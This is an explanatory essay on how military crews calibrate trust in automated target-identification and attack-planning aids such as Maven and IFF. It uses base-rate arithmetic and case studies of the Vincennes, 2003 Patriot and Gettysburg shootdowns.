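# How military operators trust target identification and attack-planning aids

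## What are these aids, and what does it mean to trust them the right amount?

Armed forces use automated aids to identify detected objects, pick out possible targets and plan attacks. Some of these aids are decades old, such as the radio equipment that lets an aircraft identify itself to a friendly radar. Others, such as software that marks possible targets in drone video, became widespread only in the last few years. A decision-support system presents, ranks or recommends options and leaves the decision to a person. Because every aid makes mistakes, that person has to judge when to follow it, sometimes within seconds. Researchers usually describe this as a problem of trust. An operator who trusts an aid too much will accept its errors, and one who trusts it too little will reject good advice. In combat, either mistake can kill friendly troops or civilians, or let an enemy attack through.

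### One target, from detection to approval

Suppose a radar picks up a low-flying helicopter near a front line. The combat system opens a track, a record of the object's position, movement and assigned identity. Someone now has to decide whether the helicopter is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown, which the services call combat identification. The oldest aid for this is identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends out a coded question and treats a valid coded reply as evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The helicopter sends no reply and lands in a clearing, where a drone's camera finds it. Automatic target recognition (software that compares an object's image or radar signature with known types) then classifies it as an enemy transport.

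The next step is nomination, in which a person or a machine proposes the helicopter as a target. The best-known American system for this is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes how it works in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and put a yellow box around each. A user can select a target and compare nearby strike assets by time to strike and other constraints.

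That comparison is already part of attack planning, where the software also makes proposals. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes an "AI Asset Tasking Recommender", which proposes an aircraft or other platform and a munition for each target. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US forces also used Maven to find the friendly unit best placed to strike and to generate courses of action, including the direction of attack. A commander then approves, changes or rejects the plan. Defense One (2026) also lists damage assessment, which follows the strike, as one of Maven's three core functions.

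The more targets an aid recommends, the less time people have to check each one. The head of the US agency that then oversaw Maven put its capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and Tom's Hardware cites reports that about 20 people in one Army corps matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to examine 1,000 recommendations an hour, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's time. But the two figures come from separate claims, and neither measures how many recommendations people examined. In 2021, Konaev, Huang and Chahal still judged machine-learning systems largely unready for operations because they did well in stable test environments but could not reliably handle new situations (*Trusted Partners*). By September 2026, a Pentagon official put the number of personnel using Maven above 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K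 personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

### Reporting a state and recommending an action

An aid that labels the helicopter "friend" makes a factual claim, which is true or false regardless of what anyone does next. Other aids recommend an action, such as striking with a particular munition. Whether to strike depends on the helicopter's identity, but also on who else is in the clearing, whether the munition would be more useful elsewhere, and whether it would be better to wait. An operator can therefore accept the identification and still reject the strike.

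Real screens can mix claims about what an object is with hints about what to do to it. In Maven, blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, while a yellow box marks a "potential target", a label that does both. Claims about what an object is also differ in how much reliance they warrant. *Explain To Decide*, a 2023 review of research on AI explanations, uses an identification aid as its example and separates reliance on a "friendly" response from reliance on an "unknown" one, because "unknown" leaves open what the soldier in view is. An operator could reasonably act on "friendly" almost every time and treat "unknown" as little more than a prompt to look harder.

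### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of following the aid's output or letting it stand. Operators' beliefs about an aid affect how much they trust it, and trust shapes their intention to rely on it, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but follow it anyway because the workload leaves no time to check its output.

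So a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice when they should.

Lee and See equate an aid's trustworthiness with its capability, and they call an operator's trust calibrated when it matches that capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the aid's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See also describe two properties that people often leave out. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, so an operator with poor resolution trusts an excellent aid and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator with specific trust might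 rely on the software to find helicopters but doubt its ability to tell a troop transport from an air ambulance, especially in fog.

The older literature describes errors in relying on aids with two terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Misuse, or over-reliance, is following an aid when one should not, and disuse, or under-reliance, is neglecting an aid that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Their example of disuse is the paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

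Two tendencies can produce these failures. Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated output in place of checking the evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that, in severe cases, people favour the output even when contrary evidence is in front of them. Automation bias leads to commission errors, in which the operator acts on a wrong output, and omission errors, in which the operator fails to act because the aid gave no prompt. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is known to be good.

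Bias is a tendency, and one mistaken decision to follow an aid does not by itself show it. An operator may follow an aid with an excellent record, find no contrary evidence and still be wrong because the aid failed. Calling that a bias would require some sign that the operator skipped an available check.

### Four outcomes

Crossing the quality of the advice with the operator's response gives four possibilities.

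| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance (disuse) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (misuse) | Justified override |

A commission error falls in the lower left cell. So does an omission error, if we count the aid's silence as advice that nothing needs attention.

To place a real event in the table, an investigator has to know what the aid displayed, what the operator did and what was there. The Arms Control Association reports that after news media showed destroyed civilian facilities in Iran, critics of the American strikes blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and needless civilian casualties. The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate. The destruction is evidence of the outcome, but it doesn't establish whether software nominated the sites, whether an analyst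 checked them, or whether people made any mistakes without an aid.

The table also doesn't show whether advice changed an operator's decision, since an operator who follows correct advice may have reached the same answer alone. Some researchers therefore record a person's judgement before showing the advice and look only at cases where the two conflict. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method, which yields two measures: how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a judgement first. This method better isolates the effect of the advice, but operators with only seconds to decide will rarely work that way, and 20 of the 22 experiments used novices.

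### An aid that is right 80 times in 100

Suppose an aid labels 100 objects "hostile" or "not hostile" and gets 80 right. Because there are only two labels, an operator who rejects one is choosing the other. Here is how four operators would do with this aid.

| Operator | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
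| Always follows | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Follows 80%, at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Can tell some errors from successes | 76 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 88 |

The random follower makes 12 fewer right decisions than an operator who always follows the aid. The random follower's average level of reliance still looks perfect, because they follow the aid 80% of the time and it is right 80% of the time. If both kinds of error are equally bad, an operator who correctly believes that the aid is right 80% of the time, and who has no other evidence about the object, should follow it every time.

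An operator needs evidence about the particular case to do better than 80. Let *r* be the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects and *q* the share of correct advice that the operator rejects. The operator then makes 80(1 − *q*) + 20*r* right decisions, which exceeds 80 only when *r* is more than four times *q*. The last operator in the table rejects 60% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones, so *r* is 12 times *q*. For an aid that is right 95 times in 100, *r* must be more than 19 times *q*. It is therefore harder for a person to improve on a better aid by overruling it, which is a difficulty for any policy that relies on human review to catch the remaining errors.

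Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formalize this separation in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker on the same task and split the shortfall into two parts, one from following the aid too often or too rarely and one from failing to tell cases apart. Which part is larger depends on the available evidence. If the random follower had only the aid's label, the 12 lost decisions come from rejecting it too often. If other sensors would have exposed all 20 of the aid's errors, 80% was the right rate, but the follower rejected the wrong 20 cases.

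### Hits, false alarms and thresholds

Signal detection theory describes this kind of sorting in terms of a detector that scores how hostile each object looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a set level, called the decision threshold. An alarm on a hostile object is a hit, and an alarm on any other object is a false alarm. Sensitivity is how well the scores separate hostile objects from the rest. Lowering the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, so getting more hits at the same false alarm rate requires better sensitivity.

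How much an operator should trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of hostile objects among everything the detector scans. Suppose 20 of 1,000 objects are hostile, and the detector raises an alarm for 90% of the hostile ones and 5% of the others. It will produce 18 hits and 49 false alarms. It classifies about 95% of all objects correctly, yet only 27% of its alarms are for hostile objects. If half the objects were hostile, about 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Parasuraman and Riley write that designers often set the trade-off between false alarms and omissions without considering the base rate, and that much disuse results because operators stop paying attention after repeated false alarms. A single reliability figure can therefore mislead operators badly. They need to know how often each kind of output is right in conditions like the ones they face.

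The same terms apply to the operator, who is in effect trying to detect the aid's mistakes. Overriding bad advice is a hit, and rejecting good advice is a false alarm. The operator's general trust in the aid works like a threshold, since it sets how much doubt they need before overruling the output. Sensitivity is the operator's ability to tell good advice from bad, and raising or lowering trust across the board does not improve it.

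In an experiment with used cars, extra information from an AI model mostly made people more willing to follow its advice, whether the advice was good or bad. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from a model that was right in 75% of cases. Some saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or written explanations, or both. Following every verdict would have scored 75%, but the four groups scored between 61.8% and 66.9%. Overruling a model that accurate improves a person's score only if they reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they reject correct advice. The group that saw only the overall verdict rejected 43.8% of wrong verdicts and 32.2% of correct ones, a ratio of 1.4. The group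 that saw the most information rejected 35.4% and 22.6%, a ratio of 1.6. People were especially likely to be persuaded when they could see that the separate verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement gave no information about correctness. The participants were lay people paid a flat £2.50 rather than trained crews, so the size of these effects should not be carried over to combat, but the pattern is still a warning for systems that merge many sources into one picture.

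All these counts treat errors as equal, but in combat some errors are worse than others. If a "hostile" label is right 80% of the time, and shooting a friend is more than four times as bad as sparing an enemy, then an operator with no other evidence should hold fire even though the label is probably correct. This decision depends on how certain the operator must be before firing, and a commander can defend that threshold without distrusting the aid.

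Calibration also requires that someone can eventually tell whether the advice was correct. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this holds for well-defined problems with known options and outcomes, but that researchers have also applied the idea to open-ended problems, where it does not fit. Later evidence can establish the helicopter's identity, but there may never be a way to check whether striking it at once was better than waiting an hour, because nobody sees what the other choice would have led to.

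## What can a friend-or-foe signal tell an operator?

The helicopter in the earlier example sent no reply to the radar's coded question. How strongly an operator should take that silence as a sign of an enemy depends on how often friendly aircraft also fail to reply and on how many of the aircraft in the area are friendly.

### From query to track

An IFF exchange needs an interrogator, which sends the question, and a transponder on the other aircraft, which sends the answer. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), describes the exchange in detail. The Office was a research body of the US Congress, and it studied the subject after friendly fire caused 24% of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. (Fratricide is the military term for attacking one's own side by mistake.)

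When a radar detects an object, the interrogator sends a query towards it from an antenna that points the same way as the radar's. In the older modes, the query is a pair of radio pulses at 1,030 megahertz, and the gap between them determines what the transponder sends back. A gap of 8 microseconds (millionths of a second) requests an identity code, and one of 21 microseconds requests altitude. Every antenna also sends some energy in directions it isn't pointing, so some interrogators send a "suppressor" pulse in those directions. A transponder that receives the suppressor pulse more strongly than the query does not reply, because the radar must be pointing at something else.

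The transponder replies at 1,090 megahertz, in all directions. Two marker pulses, 20.3 microseconds apart, open and close the reply. The 12 time slots between them can each contain a pulse or be empty, which makes 4,096 possible codes.

The interrogator decodes the reply, and the combat system then attaches it to a track, mainly by matching the reply to the direction of the radar beam. A "friend" label on a screen therefore depends on two claims that can be false independently: that somebody sent a valid reply, and that the sender was the tracked object.

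### What the modes add

Military and civil aircraft share much of this equipment. Civil aviation adopted the military frequencies and one of the military modes in the 1950s. The main modes now divide as follows.

| Mode | Users | What the reply conveys | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | Mission code | No |
| 2 | Military | Unit code | No |
| 3/A | Military and civil | Four-digit code that air traffic control assigns to the aircraft | No |
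| C | Military and civil | Altitude | No |
| S | Mainly civil | Permanent number unique to the aircraft, plus other data | No |
| 4 | Military | That the transponder holds the current key | Yes |
| 5 | Military | The same, with codes that change every few seconds | Yes |

Only the encrypted modes provide strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Pilots set the unencrypted identity codes by hand, so an enemy with an ordinary transponder could set one too. A civil code suggests that a track may be an airliner, and air defence crews should take it seriously, but it isn't proof. Mode 4, which is encrypted, can identify a friend but not a foe. RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe*, an engineering reference page, is therefore half right at best when it calls Mode 4 "the only true method of determining friend or foe".

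Work on an encrypted mode began in 1954 because an enemy could imitate the signals of an open system. A fake query can make friendly aircraft reveal their positions, and a fake reply can let an enemy fly through the defences as a friend. A Mode 4 query therefore carries up to 32 pulses of encrypted information, and a transponder replies only if they are valid. The reply is three pulses, sent after one of 16 possible delays.

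Mode 4's code changed once a day, according to Asia Times, so an enemy who recorded a valid query could rebroadcast it and trigger friendly transponders until the next change. Military users also considered the system easy to jam. Mode 5 changes the code every few seconds, so a recording soon becomes useless. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal year 2014 report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes two more additions. A random delay before each reply keeps the replies of closely spaced aircraft from overlapping. A "lethal interrogation" is a shooter's last query before firing, and it can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby.

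These features help only if every system involved supports them. In a joint exercise off the US East Coast in June 2013, many aircraft and ground systems worked together properly, but DOT&E concluded that the Army's Patriot missile batteries and the Navy's Aegis warships needed to improve before they could make full use of lethal interrogation. The Pentagon required all its systems to convert to Mode 5 by June 2020. It has since stopped generating Mode 4 keys, according to Collins Aerospace, which makes the equipment. A friendly aircraft that still relied on those keys would presumably be unable to give a valid reply.

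### Why silence means only "unknown"

A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because friends can produce one easily and enemies rarely can. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because enemies, neutral aircraft and friends with a problem may all fail to reply. *Avoiding Fratricide*, the chapter on general principles in the same congressional report, calls cooperative systems (those in which the target takes part) "really just friend identifiers". The label "unknown" describes the state of the evidence rather than a type of aircraft, and operators should not treat it as "probably hostile" without further information.

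A friendly aircraft can fail to reply for many ordinary reasons. Its transponder can break or be destroyed in battle. A crew can load the wrong key, which is presumably more likely when keys are awkward to handle. Some US Army air defence units in Europe complained that protecting the keys got in the way of training. IFF also needs a clear line between the two antennas, which a hill or the aircraft's own body in a turn can block.

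Sometimes an aircraft doesn't reply because its crew has turned the transponder off. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they switched off their transponders as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a query, even a friendly one, would give them away. Others reported doing the same near the Mediterranean years later. A pilot may have good reason to distrust the transponder, but switching it off makes a missing reply a less reliable sign to the crew on the ground that an aircraft is hostile.

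Other faults can cut off replies from many aircraft at once, such as when an enemy jams the signals or the interrogator stops working. At the start of the 2013 exercise, the Aegis system could not come online because the published procedure for starting its Mode 5 interrogator was wrong. Operators do not always know about such faults. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet in December 2024, the watchstanders did not know that their IFF was not working, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports from the Navy's investigation.

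When an aircraft doesn't reply, operators can check whether aircraft they already know to be friendly are still replying. If those have also stopped, the fault is probably in the operators' own interrogator or in the signal path. If they are all replying normally, the silent aircraft is more suspect, though it could still be a friend with a dead transponder.

A neutral aircraft such as an airliner has no military key, so it cannot answer in Mode 4 or 5 even if its equipment works perfectly and its crew makes no mistakes.

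### How an enemy can appear as a friend

A valid reply can mislead too, though it should do so far less often. The most likely cause is that the combat system attaches the reply to the wrong track. If an enemy fighter is chasing a friendly one, both may be in the same radar beam, and the system may attach the friend's reply to the enemy's track. In the older modes, replies from aircraft at similar distances can also overlap so badly that the interrogator can decode neither. The system can also mix up the tracks of aircraft flying close together, so a correct label can move to the wrong object after the reply has arrived.

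The other way is for the enemy to obtain a valid reply. Stolen keys compromise the system until the services distribute new ones. Coalitions make this harder to prevent, because allies need compatible keys and equipment to avoid shooting at each other, and a temporary ally may later become an enemy. New keys shut a former ally out of the American system, but that country keeps the hardware and whatever it has learned about the encryption.

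### How likely is a silent track to be friendly?

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much silence should change an operator's mind. Let *f* be the share of tracks that are friendly and *r* the share of friends that reply when queried. If every track is either friendly or hostile, and no enemy can reply, then the probability that a silent track is friendly is

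*f*(1 − *r*) / [*f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)].

The top line is the share of all tracks that are friendly and silent. The bottom line adds the enemy tracks, all of which are silent. The table applies the rule to 1,000 tracks, using numbers invented to show the pattern.

| Friendly share of tracks | Friends that reply | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Chance that a silent track is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
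| 50% | 95% | 25 | 500 | 5% |
| 90% | 95% | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 98% | 95% | 49 | 20 | 71% |
| 90% | 70% (fault) | 270 | 100 | 73% |

The equipment is identical in the first three rows, so silence divides the odds that a track is friendly by 20 in each, because only one friend in 20 fails to reply. When nine tracks in ten are friendly, the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:20. When 98% are friendly, they fall from 49:1 to 49:20, so an aircraft that doesn't reply is still more likely to be a friend than an enemy.

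This matters most to the side that controls the air. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* predicted that in wars where the United States had overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft would probably be friendly, and a missing reply would probably not justify firing. A crew that learned to treat a missing reply as strong evidence of an enemy when the two sides were evenly matched could keep doing so when most aircraft were friendly, where that inference would be badly wrong.

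In the last row, 90% of aircraft are still friendly, but an unnoticed fault means that only 70% of the friendly ones get a valid reply through. The chance that a silent track is friendly has risen to 73%, while an operator who does not know about the fault still puts it at 31%. The operator could not detect this mistake from the track itself. To calibrate their trust in IFF, operators therefore need up-to-date knowledge of whether the interrogator and the friendly transponders are working.

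Neutral aircraft make silence harder to interpret because they don't reply either. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 tracks are friendly, 60 are hostile and 40 are airliners. If 95% of the friends reply, 145 tracks are silent: 45 friends, 60 enemies and 40 airliners. A silent track then has a 69% chance of being something other than a friend, but only a 41% chance of being an enemy. An operator who takes "not friendly" to mean "hostile" would therefore put the chance of an enemy at 69% instead of 41%.

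Stolen codes make both a reply and silence less informative. In the earlier case of 900 friends and 100 enemies, if half the enemies can send a valid reply, a track that replies is still 94% likely to be friendly, because friends far outnumber enemies. If half of all tracks were hostile, the figure would be only 66%. With 900 friends and 100 enemies, a silent track is now 47% likely to be friendly, up from 31% without stolen codes.

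### What a crew does with an unknown

Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a unit may use force, set the threshold for firing according to the harm each mistake would cause. *Avoiding Fratricide* contrasts two cases. A single attacker that gets through to an aircraft carrier may disable a ship with thousands of people aboard, so during hostilities the US Navy treated an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it could show that it was friendly or at least not a threat. Fighters defending a wide area of NATO territory needed positive evidence that an aircraft was hostile before attacking it, because an intruder they let pass would meet further layers of defence.

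A crew defending a carrier could therefore fire on a silent track that a crew defending a wide front would leave alone, even if the track had the same 31% chance of being friendly in both cases. The carrier's defenders most need a system that reliably identifies friends. The area defenders already assume that an unknown may be friendly, so another friend identifier would help them little, and they need something that can identify an enemy.

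Crews themselves may also require less certainty before shooting when they feel in more danger. In training exercises, gunners who had just come under simulated air attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. Part of this shift may be sensible, since one attacker makes a second more likely. But nobody had taught the gunners to make this adjustment, and nothing ensures that they adjust by the right amount.

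### Other evidence about a silent track

Friendly units also report their own positions over data links, radio networks that carry information between combat systems. If a friendly aircraft reports itself at the position of the silent track, the crew has good reason to hold fire. A missing report has the same weakness as a missing IFF reply, because friendly units can drop off the network. In the 2013 exercise, some command systems also could not directly pass on Mode 5 identifications over Link 16, the main US and NATO tactical data link, because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard. One unit could know that an aircraft was friendly while another on the network saw it as unknown.

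Commanders can also use an aircraft's position to help identify it. They have long set aside strips of airspace for missile batteries and kept friendly aircraft out, except in corridors that they move often so the enemy cannot learn them. Any aircraft in the strip but outside a corridor counts as hostile. This method depends on friendly pilots navigating accurately and knowing that day's corridors. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly aircraft violated the Army's air defence areas many times. Patriot crews shot none of them down because they had standing orders not to fire at aircraft. If they had followed the usual rule of treating such aircraft as hostile, some of those mistakes could have been fatal.

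Long-range radar can sometimes follow an aircraft from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield. This is almost the strongest evidence there can be that an aircraft is hostile, but it holds only while the track is unbroken. If the aircraft passes behind a mountain or close to another aircraft, the radar may pick up an echo afterwards that can't be matched to a particular aircraft.

Other methods examine the aircraft itself and need no help from its crew, so they can in principle identify an enemy. Spinning fan blades shift the frequency of a radar echo in a pattern that identifies the engine, but different aircraft can share an engine type. The Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport, for example, use the same one. High-resolution radar uses pulses short enough to pick out parts of an airframe, and compares the result with a catalogue of known aircraft. The catalogue has to cover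 each aircraft from every angle, because a side view looks very different from a head-on view.

An operator who identifies an aircraft's type perfectly may still not know whose it is. In the Gulf War, Iraq and France were on opposing sides, and both flew French-made aircraft. Test-range exercises at the time of the 1993 congressional report suggested that a few per cent of the targets these methods labelled hostile were friendly. Newer sensors may do better, but when nearly all the aircraft in the air are friendly, even a small error rate can cause as many friendly deaths as the enemy does.

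Looking at the aircraft may not settle the matter, because people also misidentify aircraft by eye. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* recounts how, in 1994, two American F-15 pilots tried to identify two US Army Black Hawk helicopters visually over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi Mi-24s and shot them down. IFF interrogation had also failed, and all 26 people aboard died. In experiments for the Canadian military, summarized by Bryant (2009) in *Combat Identification (15au)*, uncertainty about a target's appearance and behaviour affected how accurately people identified it.

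### When two checks are really one

A crew with several kinds of evidence can identify targets much more reliably than a crew with one, provided the checks do not fail together. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* gives a hypothetical example in which IFF fails to recognize 10% of friends and a radar-signature check wrongly labels 10% of friends hostile. If the two errors are unrelated, only 1% of friends (10% of 10%) will fail both checks. The report adds in a footnote that real systems may not be independent, since battle damage might both change an aircraft's radar signature and knock out its transponder.

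That footnote changes the answer considerably. Suppose that 5% of friendly aircraft have damage that defeats both checks, and that the checks' other errors are independent. Each check still fails on 10% of friends, but both now fail on about 5.3%, more than five times the earlier figure. Among 900 friends and 100 enemies, with both checks flagging every enemy, the list of apparent enemies would contain 47 friends, about a third of the list, instead of the 9 predicted by the independent calculation.

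Identification failures often share a cause. When an aircraft fails to answer in Mode 4, Mode 3 and Mode C, the three failures count as only one test if all the replies come from one transponder with one power supply. A data link may repeat one ship's mistaken label to a dozen others, whose agreement then adds no evidence. A pilot who hears "hostile" over the radio before looking at an aircraft may see what the controller led them to expect. TWZ reports that Link 16 on the Gettysburg was degraded during the same hours as IFF, so the crew had a weakened backup when they most needed it.

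The order of the checks also matters. Because equipment that can identify an enemy is expensive and scarce, the congressional report suggests using it only on aircraft that have failed to answer an IFF query. This is a sensible way to ration it, but the only friends who reach the second check are then those whose transponders have failed, and they are more likely than other friends to be damaged. In the example above, the radar-signature check mislabels 10% of all friends but 53% of the silent ones. The crew needs the second figure, which a test on undamaged aircraft with working transponders would not reveal.

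## What part did trust play in attacks on the wrong aircraft?

Crews have fired on friendly and civilian aircraft both when their identification equipment worked and when it did not. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner although the ship's radar data were accurate. In 2003 Patriot missile crews shot down two coalition jets that their software had classified as missiles. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets while the sailors on watch did not know that their identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty. Kahn and colleagues treat the Patriot shootdowns as cases of bias towards the machine and the Vincennes shootdown as a case of bias towards human judgement. The investigations partly support this contrast, but they also describe stressed crews, broken equipment and questionable orders, any of which might explain the mistakes.

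### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. It was one of the first ships to carry Aegis, a combat system that links radar, displays and missile control. At 6:47 Greenwich time, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at it, killing 290 people.

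Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the U.S. Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Aegis had recorded the radar data and every button the console operators pressed, so his team could compare what each display showed with what people said it showed. The recordings show that the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off and stayed inside a commercial air corridor 20 miles wide. It answered IFF queries in Mode 3 with the code that the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned.

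The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them. This belief began about three minutes into the flight, when an operator picked up an IFF reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. The reply was real, but it did not come from the airliner, which was not sending Mode 2. The operator's equipment accepted replies only from a chosen band of distances, called the range gate, and he had set it over Bandar Abbas. To keep the gate on the aircraft, he would have had to move it by hand. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, and investigators thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The Mode 2 signal never came back, and the ship's main radar system recorded only Mode 3. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the ship's command centre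 questioned the F-14 label.

The crew's second mistake was about the aircraft's altitude. Shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. His own console would have shown its altitude rising, and General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, concluded that he could not have been reading from it. The captain's adviser on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the reports on without looking. He later said of the colleagues who gave him the reports, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and watching a large screen that could not display altitude in real time, so he relied on what his adviser told him.

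The crew relied too much on a single Mode 2 reply, which they treated as proof of an F-14, and too little on a steady record of Mode 3 replies and rising altitude. This under-reliance doesn't seem to have come from distrust, because the evidence suggests that people failed to look at the altitude, not that they looked at it and disbelieved it.

Kahn and colleagues overstate what Aegis could do when they write that it identified the aircraft as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. It supplied the aircraft's altitude, course and IFF code, from which a person could have inferred that it was an airliner.

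Some of the other evidence did fit an attack. The aircraft took off 27 minutes behind any scheduled airline departure and flew three or four miles off the centre of the corridor, although airliners usually kept to the middle. Its crew did not answer repeated radio warnings. Its speed, about 380 knots, was within the range American forces had observed for Iranian F-14s on patrol. Even so, a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

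The two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Crist thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, and argued that the F-14 label was not critical either, because without it the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, however, the captain had permission to fire at 20 miles but held back because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions he would have expected from an attacker. This counts against Crowe's view, since contrary evidence could evidently still delay the captain. But by Crowe's account the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, so a correct report would have left the captain very little time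 to change his mind.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles and to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. They had no assigned role against aircraft. On 23 March, local time, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and on 2 April they destroyed an American F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. Three airmen died in the two shootdowns. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that had been mistaken for an enemy missile site.

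John Hawley, who studied human performance at the Army Research Laboratory, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. (MANPRINT was the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The crews' job was to engage these two kinds of target. If the software had correctly classified both jets as aircraft, they would have been outside the crews' mission whatever their nationality.

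The label would probably have done no harm if IFF had marked the jets as friends. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode then in use, "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The Board could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it. The Register (2004) reports that the British inquiry linked the Tornado's loss to a failure of the aircraft's own IFF. The article also describes inexperienced American troops who depended heavily on technology but lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the jet.

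Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes put tracks in the wrong category. Hawley writes that developers did not fully address these faults when they updated the software, and that the information never reached training or procedures. Without this information, the crews went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, and their trust in it was badly calibrated.

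People could still have stopped at least one of the shots. According to Kahn and colleagues, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents. In this mode the system picks out a threat but a person has to approve the engagement, and in these incidents the person did. The Defense Science Board describes largely automatic operation, with operators "trained to trust the system's software". This would make sense in a heavy missile attack, when a crew might be killed before it finished examining each track, but in 30 days of war, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

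Hawley calls the result automation bias and traces it to the Army as an institution. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Over 25 years, the crew's work had also gradually changed from operating the equipment by hand to supervising a machine that did most of the work. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because in one sense they did what the Army had trained them to do.

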